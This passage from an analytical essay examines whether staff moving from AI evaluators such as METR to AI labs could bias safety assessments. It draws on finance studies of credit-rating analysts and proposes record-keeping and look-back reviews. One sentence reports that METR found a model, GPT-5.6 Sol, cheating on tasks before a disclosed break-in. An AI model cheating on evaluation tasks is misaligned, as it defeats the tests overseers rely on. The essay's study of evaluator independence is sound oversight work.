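Even exact dates for each move would not show when job talks began, which is the most important date. The METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic in November 2026 had not left METR, so that person is not among the fifteen moves and has no interval to calculate. An evaluator in that position has a clearer conflict of interest than someone who first hears from a recruiter after finishing a test. A cooling-off period counted from the first day at the lab would not address this conflict either, unless it were long enough to make early job talks pointless.

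### Why a count cannot reveal bias

A count of staff moves doesn't show what people had concluded in their evaluations. Suppose two evaluation organizations each lose three researchers to the same lab, so both have a net direction of +3. At one, the three had gone easy on the lab's models for months. At the other, they had been the lab's harshest critics, and the lab hired them for that reason.

The hope of a job at a lab can also influence people who never move. Someone at an evaluator may soften a report in the hope of an offer that never comes. A tally of moves would miss this influence, and so would a comparison of those who left with those who stayed, if many who stayed had hoped to leave.

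To detect bias, researchers need to compare judgments with an independent standard, and the best-known attempts to do this are in finance. Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's grade how likely borrowers are to repay. The borrower usually pays for the rating, and analysts often leave for better-paid jobs at organizations the agency rates.

*Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) examines analysts who went to work for firms they had rated. Ratings can rise because a firm has become safer, so the researchers used another agency's ratings of the same firm as a benchmark. Their difference-in-differences method measures how the gap between the two agencies' ratings changes as the analyst's departure approaches. If both agencies raise a firm by one grade, there is no sign of favoritism, but a rise from only the departing analyst's agency needs an explanation other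 than the firm becoming safer.

One study found that analysts inflated their ratings of future employers before switching jobs. The same analysts did not inflate their ratings of other firms, so they were probably not just optimistic by temperament. The inflated ratings were also less informative when compared with market measures of the firms' credit quality. This is fairly direct evidence that the prospect of a particular job can bias a judgment.

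*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) summarized research that appeared in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2020 and points mostly the other way. Kempf traced the careers of 245 Moody's analysts who had worked on 24,406 ratings of securitized products from 2000 to 2009. Banks create these products by bundling loans such as mortgages and selling shares in the bundle. Of the analysts, 27% later joined a prestigious investment bank that sold products Moody's rated, and 13% joined one whose products they had rated personally.

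Kempf measured an analyst's accuracy by how much Moody's later corrected their initial ratings. A separate team made those corrections, so analysts could not protect their own records. She compared each analyst with colleagues rating similar products at the same time, so that a bad year in the mortgage market would not count against everyone who covered mortgages. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate (better than roughly five out of six colleagues, if accuracy follows a bell curve) were 78% more likely to be hired by one of the banks, a rise of 5.5 percentage points.

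Kempf tested whether the chance of a bank job made analysts work harder, since the banks may simply have picked the most able people, who would have been accurate anyway. The tests used sudden changes in the banks' demand for staff, and the departures of colleagues who had started in the same year but rated different products. Both suggested that a one-standard-deviation rise in the chance of being hired improved accuracy by 38% to 44%.

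#### How a better job can improve the work

The working paper, Kempf (2017), in *The Job Rating Game*, sets out the reasoning in a short model. An analyst chooses how much effort, *e*, to put into the work. The analyst's expected benefit is

*U*(*e*) = *w*₀ + *p*(*e*)Δ − *C*(*e*),

where *w*₀ is the fixed salary at the agency, *p*(*e*) is the chance of being hired by a bank, Δ is the lifetime gain from moving there, and *C*(*e*) is the cost of the effort. The best choice is the point at which *C*′(*e*) = *p*′(*e*)Δ. In words, the analyst keeps working harder until a little more effort costs as much as it adds to the expected value of a bank job. If an extra hour a week raises the chance of a $1 million gain by one percentage point, that hour is worth $10,000 to the analyst.

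The model applies to AI evaluators only in part. Δ may be very large, given what labs pay in shares. But *p*(*e*) has to rise with good work, so the employer must be able to recognize accuracy and want to hire for it. A bank could look up how an analyst's ratings had held up, but a lab seldom has as clear a record of an evaluator's accuracy, and some of the people making the hiring decision may have been annoyed by the evaluator's reports. OpenAI hired Balesni even though his papers were unflattering about its models. This fits the model if labs value skill, but he is one person.

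#### Why the two studies differ

The studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. According to Kempf, optimism in general did not improve an analyst's chances of a job with banks, but optimism about one bank's products improved the chances of a job at that bank. ProMarket adds that analysts' accuracy on their future employers' products began to decline during their last year at Moody's, when Cornaggia and colleagues' result would predict a problem.

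Kempf thinks the disagreement comes from which moves a study includes. Studies that look only at people who had dealt with their future employer tend to find favoritism, while studies that include everyone who left for the industry tend to find better work. Among analysts at Moody's, the improvement in work probably outweighed the favoritism, because in a given period they were almost four times as likely to join a bank whose products they were not rating as one whose products they were.

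This makes the encouraging result less likely to carry over to AI, which looks more like the cases in which researchers found favoritism. An analyst who wanted to work in banking could impress many banks without rating their products. But METR, Apollo and UK AISI all test models from each of the main labs, so a researcher there who wants a lab job will often apply to a company that their organization has recently assessed.

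It also weakens Kempf's policy advice. She warns that a broad ban on analysts joining banks would remove a strong incentive for good work, and suggests that a ban limited to banks an analyst has recently rated would do less harm. At an evaluator with a few dozen people and three main companies to test, the limited ban could cover nearly every lab job its staff might want. Assigning each researcher to only one or two labs would keep some jobs open, but a small team doesn't always have enough people to do that.

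### The data an AI study would need

Researchers could copy either design if evaluators kept the right records. They would need to know who wrote the conclusions of each assessment, as opposed to who ran the tests or fixed the software. They would also need dated career histories for everyone involved, including people who stayed, and the date any job discussions began. Public CVs of the kind Lucca and colleagues used could supply most of the career histories, but only evaluators could supply the rest of the information.

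The harder problem is finding an independent standard. Using Cornaggia and colleagues' method would require two evaluators to answer the same question about the same model without seeing each other's results. METR and Apollo both examined GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026 but asked different questions, so a difference between their reports would be weak evidence of leniency. The British and American institutes evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly, which is good practice for other reasons but means their results can't serve as an independent benchmark.

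Kempf's design would instead compare an assessment with what people learned later. METR, for example, would score well for finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tasks, a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Most assessments are not followed by a disclosure like this. If an evaluator judges a risk to be low and nothing happens, the judgment may have been right, the company may have been lucky, or its safeguards may have worked. Evaluators could make their conclusions easier to check by giving probabilities for specific events, such as the discovery of a serious safeguard failure within six months of release.

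Even with perfect records, there may be too few assessments to detect bias. Suppose fair evaluators clear a model 50% of the time, and those hoping for a job at the company clear it 70% of the time. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 93 assessments from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias that large. Kempf had more than 24,000 ratings, while CAISI had completed just over 40 evaluations by May 2026. Only six people are known to have left any evaluator directly for a lab.

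A review of individual cases could start much sooner. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American financial reform, requires rating agencies to disclose when analysts move to organizations they helped rate, and to conduct look-back reviews of the analysts' earlier work. Cornaggia and colleagues based their study on these disclosures. An evaluator could adopt both practices without a law. When a researcher left for a lab they had recently tested, a colleague with no ties to that lab would reread the evidence, rescore some of the results and correct the report if necessary.

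METR could do this for most of its work at modest cost. But if one of the six employees inside Anthropic took a job there, only the other five could review that person's work unless Anthropic let someone else in.
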